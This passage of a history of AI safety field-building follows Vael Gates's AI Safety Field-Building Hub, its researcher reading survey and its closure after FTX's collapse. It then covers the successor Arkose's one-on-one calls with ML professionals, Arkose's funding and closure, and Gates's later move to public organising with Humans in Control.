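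Gates accepted that the items differed in content as well as presentation, and that the write-up should have made this clearer. The survey had no data on what researchers later thought after each reading. Including agreement in the overall score put texts with bolder claims at a disadvantage, although Carlsmith's talk also came last for liking and informativeness.

The best evidence against the objection is the success of Gates's talk, which is largely about alignment and existential risk. Researchers were apparently willing to hear about these topics when the speaker discussed their colleagues' doubts. But the talk is only one item, and Gates was one of the people running the survey.

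One reader defended starting with uncontroversial material because it might get researchers thinking about the subject and make them more receptive later. Another was alarmed and wanted people to choose arguments for their truth, not for how well they persuade. The first replied that suggesting a topic leaves people free to reject the conclusion, and said they would be happy for sceptics to use the same approach on them.

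Another critic thought the survey assumed that the arguments were right and only their framing needed work. Gates responded by pointing to the interview results, which include many researchers' objections, and added that someone with selfish goals might rationally work on AI even if the risk was high. Selfish goals could explain why researchers ignore a danger they believe in, but not why so many of Gates's interviewees thought the arguments were wrong.

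Field later ran a survey that was closer to the test these readers wanted. Respondents rated their beliefs before and after reading a short passage, which the survey software assigned at random. One of the four passages came from the Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used, and another was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, but no passage had a clear effect on their beliefs. They read for less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past the reading stage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. Even so, how convincing people find a text seems to be a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

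### Interest and irritation

After the Hub's survey, Gates thought two of the 28 participants seemed highly interested in alignment, six more seemed "pretty interested", and two others seemed actively aggravated. Some of the eight interested participants (29 per cent of the total) may have been interested beforehand.

The count of two aggravated people was the Hub's first figure for the downside risk Gates had worried about in July. With so few participants, the true rate of aggravation could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 23 per cent. Whether four interested people for each aggravated one is a good result depends on how many of the interested people would go on to do alignment research and how much harm an aggravated researcher might do. Gates thought the ratio was "not great" and wanted better numbers before running the survey on a larger scale.

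## Aims that were dropped, the closure, and the successor Arkose

The Hub never ran the larger survey. Gates had done a fair amount of preparation and would probably have started it if the pilot had gone better and the funding had continued. By February 2023 the funding was nearly gone, and Gates was closing the Hub.

### Aims and projects that Gates gave up

In the retrospective, Gates wrote that the Hub had failed at two of its main aims. One was to take on field-building projects that other people suggested. Gates rarely wanted to do these projects more than the ones they already had, and called this "perhaps unsurprising in retrospect". Gates was also busy, and knew few people they would happily trust with a whole project. Gates did match one or two suggestions with someone ready to carry them out.

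The hub also failed at mentoring. Gates found it stressful to hire, evaluate and train people, and preferred working with a couple of people whose skills and worldview were close to their own. Gates mostly ended up treating the people they worked with as peers, or assessing their work without teaching them. Akash Wasil had thought that newcomers lacked mentors because experienced field-builders were too busy, and Gates turned out to be another example.

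Gates did provide projects and pay, and credited 19 people with work on the website, the interviews, the reading survey, or supporting tasks such as collecting data and copyediting. Gates did not say how many of the 19 were new to field-building.

From the July project list, the Hub completed only work that was already under way. Gates found a couple of potentially good candidates to hold one-on-one conversations with researchers, but nothing was "firmly set in motion", so the Hub never tested whether people other than Gates could hold them. Gates also had some early interest in pairing AI safety researchers with other AI researchers, but no time to organise it. After asking around about field-building inside OpenAI and DeepMind, Gates guessed that the companies mostly needed their own staff for it. Gates spoke to several people trying to make films about AI safety, but none seemed to be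 making the full-length feature Gates had hoped for. Gates referred some people to the Center for AI Safety but took on none of the center's projects. That ruled out the conference workshops, which had best fitted Gates's theory of impact.

Gates did not assess the Hub's impact either, joking that they were "too lazy to do one or figure out how". They wanted to know how many people had started doing alignment research who would not have done so otherwise. Gates instead cited the follow-up to the interviews and the results of the reading survey. The interviews took place before the Hub existed, so only the reading survey measured reactions to the Hub's own outreach. The Hub's website and published analyses may have influenced other people, but nobody counted how many.

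### FTX's collapse and the closure

Gates was still recruiting shortly before FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The next day, Gates stopped hiring because of "the new funding situation" and turned to existing projects. On 1 February 2023, Gates wrote that the Hub had ended. It had run for nearly three more months on money it already had.

Gates listed the funders as the FTX Future Fund, Stanford, two anonymous donors and the LTFF, but gave no amounts. The LTFF made its grant for the interviews, before the Hub opened. The size of the Future Fund's grant to the Hub does not seem to be public. The FTX Foundation (2022) put only what it called its public grants on its website, so the Hub could have received a grant that was not listed there.

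Future Fund grantees also had to worry about clawbacks, in which the people recovering money for a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes demand the return of payments it made earlier. American law allows this for some payments up to two years old, and the Future Fund had existed for less than one year. A small project that had already paid its contractors might owe money it no longer had. Gates mentioned clawbacks as a familiar topic of conversation but did not say whether the Hub returned anything. The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, planned to return its $1.25 million grant. In a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki, it said the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

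The LTFF, another funder, raised its standards for grants at the end of 2022 because there was less money for such projects overall. According to Bergal and colleagues, by July 2023 it had about $993,000 in reserve, roughly a month's spending at its recent rate, and had put on hold about the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that met its new standards.

The Hub stopped growing because it lacked money, but Gates wrote that problems with personal fit came first. They found field-building "quite draining", especially when they thought about impact, and before FTX collapsed they had been "trying lots of pivots" to make the work sustainable. By February they had settled into a routine they enjoyed. This account is more believable because Gates could easily have blamed everything on FTX. With FTX's money, the Hub might have hired more people and run a bigger survey, but Gates would probably still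 have given up mentoring and outside projects.

Gates planned to drop both if they found new funding. They would also rename the organisation Arkose, leaving the more ambitious name for others, and concentrate on surveys and perhaps interviews with ML researchers. Before that, they expected to take two to five months off from this work.

### A second attempt

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) includes $683,000 for Arkose. The fund advises the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute on their giving. Its process generally favours projects that excite at least one adviser over projects that all of them like, so the grant does not show that the advisers as a group believed in Arkose.

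Arkose kept the Hub's audience but built its work around calls instead of surveys. *Arkose is Closing* reports one-on-one calls with 311 mid-career ML professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96 per cent of people had only one. Arkose's approach was much more practical than Gates's 2022 interviews. The caller introduced catastrophic risks from AI, related safety research to the person's own expertise, and discussed jobs, funding and training that might suit them. Afterwards Arkose could introduce people to one of 41 experts, and it checked on the progress of 114 who had set themselves goals.

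Arkose invited 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3 per cent responded. If it kept up that pace for all 19 months, it sent about 16,000 to 41,000 invitations. Emails to authors from the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences produced 179 of the calls, which would be one for roughly every 90 to 230 invitations. The people who accepted were probably already curious about AI safety, unlike many of Gates's interviewees.

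In 2024 Gates handed Arkose over to Victoria Brook, who had a background in medicine and neuroscience and had worked for several small AI safety groups. The Hub had never managed to test whether somebody else could hold these conversations, but the handover did. In a funding appeal on Manifund, Arkose reported that 76 per cent of the 38 people who gave feedback after talking to Brook said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, compared with 79 per cent for Gates. With so few replies, a real difference of ten points or more could have been missed. Still, the result counts against Gates's early suspicion that the work required an interviewer with unusual standing among researchers.

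The response rate fell from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent after the handover. Arkose said this was because it had already contacted the most promising people on its list, and because Brook worked on British time, which left only mornings available to Americans. Gates's background at Stanford may also have attracted replies.

### What participants said about the calls

Of all the people Arkose spoke to, 52 per cent gave feedback immediately after their first call, and 78 per cent of those said it had accelerated their involvement. That gives a lower bound on the share of all participants who felt this way:

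311 × 0.52 × 0.78 ≈ 126 people

126 / 311 ≈ 41 per cent

This assumes that the call accelerated none of the people who didn't fill in the form about it. If it accelerated all of them, the share would be 89 per cent. The true share is probably closer to the lower figure, since people who liked a call have more reason to fill in the form.

Most of them expected only a small acceleration. Arkose's 2024 update gives a breakdown for the first 161 calls, based on 86 replies:

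| Expected effect of the call | Share of replies | Approximate number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration of up to 3 months | 61.6% | 53 |
| Acceleration of 3 to 12 months | 13.9% | 12 |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3.5% | 3 |
| No acceleration reported | 21% | 18 |

People made these predictions soon after a friendly conversation about their careers. Gates's interviewees had been much more likely to report a change in their beliefs than a new action at work. Arkose also sent a form six months after each call, and had received 12 replies by the time it had made 223 calls. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. The Hub had wanted these kinds of results, but they came from very few people. When a reader later asked about career changes and publications, Arkose shared a graph of the six-month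 answers and said privacy made it hard to publish specific successes.

Arkose published even less about harm. It thought people rarely found a call "actively unhelpful" and offered examples on request, but gave no count. Someone put off AI safety by a call might well not have answered the form.

### Why Arkose closed

Arkose had expected its main grant to last until May or June 2025. On 8 May, Arkose (2025) appealed for $200,000, which, with its remaining money, would have funded it for a year. It expected to make 300 to 800 more calls in that time.

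On Manifund, Arkose had estimated that 300 calls a year would cost $300,000, or about $1,000 each. Its calls so far had probably cost more. If it spent nearly all of the $683,000, the 311 calls cost about $2,200 each, though that includes setting up the organisation and running its website. Whether this was good value depends on how many calls produced an alignment researcher who would otherwise have done something else, which nobody knows. If one call in 50 did, each new researcher cost about $110,000, and if one in 500 did, each cost $1.1 million.

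In the May appeal, Arkose wrote that several funders had told it that it fell just short of their standard. It closed soon afterwards, having applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building over the previous year. By then it said it had received very little feedback, and often none, and it did not want to redesign its work to please funders without knowing what they wanted.

When a reader asked why funders had turned down a project with such positive feedback, Arkose replied that funders might fear that poor outreach would make senior people less interested in AI safety. It called this "just a guess" and expected there were other reasons too. Gates had worried about the same risk in July 2022, but no funder has publicly given it as a reason for rejecting Arkose.

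Arkose had suggested other possible weaknesses on Manifund. There might be too few mid-career researchers to contact. AI safety might not be short of researchers, or might only be short of exceptional ones. It might also be "just too hard" to change the direction of someone's career with a single call. The feedback fits the last concern well, since most people who expected any acceleration expected three months or less.

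### Outreach to academics in 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than $150 million in 2025 through its team that funds field-building. Asya Bergal, who works on that team and used to chair the LTFF, argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) that too few people want to do such work. Bergal's list of useful projects includes introductory workshops for "elite audiences", including academics, and programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area for mid-career professionals. Arkose tried to reach much the same people, though it arranged calls through unsolicited emails, while Bergal suggests events.

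Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists career advice among the things it will pay for, so one-on-one calls are not excluded. Academics can now also hear about this funding from their universities. In March, a fundraising office circulated UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) to science faculty. However, the programme mainly funds training, events and similar work, and is unlikely to give an academic lab general research funding.

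Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The survey is much less informative about established academics, because it included people at the start of their careers and Coefficient Giving found some respondents through field-building organisations.

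Bergal accepts that field-building can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, but thinks the benefits have probably been much larger. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* similarly warns that the most capable people may be easier to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives, but considers it "pretty rare" for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression. It concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey, so this is a judgement based on experience. Both have an interest in the answer, since Bergal funds field-building and 80,000 Hours does it with Coefficient Giving's support.

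One commenter on Bergal's post thought that perhaps half of the people who took up AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. The commenter would therefore put less effort into recruiting beginners. This could favour approaching experienced researchers, who need less time to become useful, but they too would have fewer years in which their research matters. Another commenter replied that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research and much more through helping others understand what is at stake. On that view, a professor who takes AI safety seriously could be valuable without switching fields, as Marius Hobbhahn had argued in 2022.

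Academics' attitudes have also changed a good deal since the Hub closed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their earlier suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion", but said safety was now a "super, super hot topic" in academia. The article also describes continuing distrust, partly because safety researchers often publish on their own forums without peer review. Publishing papers at the conferences academics already attend might fix that in a way that more invitations to talk would not.

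### From researchers to the public

When Gates handed over Arkose, they joined FAR.AI as Head of Community. FAR.AI is a non-profit that does AI safety research and runs workshops for researchers. Gates later became Head of Content, a job FAR.AI describes as leading the programme for its events. Bergal names those events among the biggest recipients of Coefficient Giving's field-building money. Funders were evidently willing to pay for some outreach to researchers, even though they had let Arkose close.

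In January 2026 Gates founded Humans in Control, which organises the American public to make AI safeguards an important issue in the 2028 presidential election. Its long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Paid staff train volunteers, who then recruit and lead teams. The organisation thinks political will is the main thing missing, whereas Gates had started the Hub because they thought alignment lacked talented researchers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field long ignored the public by design and addressed researchers, executives and policymakers instead. The Hub and Arkose had both taken this approach.

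Gates led Humans in Control for about seven months. On 10 August, Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over as executive director because the organisation wanted someone with more experience building a grassroots movement. Gates agreed to keep helping while looking for a role that suited them better.
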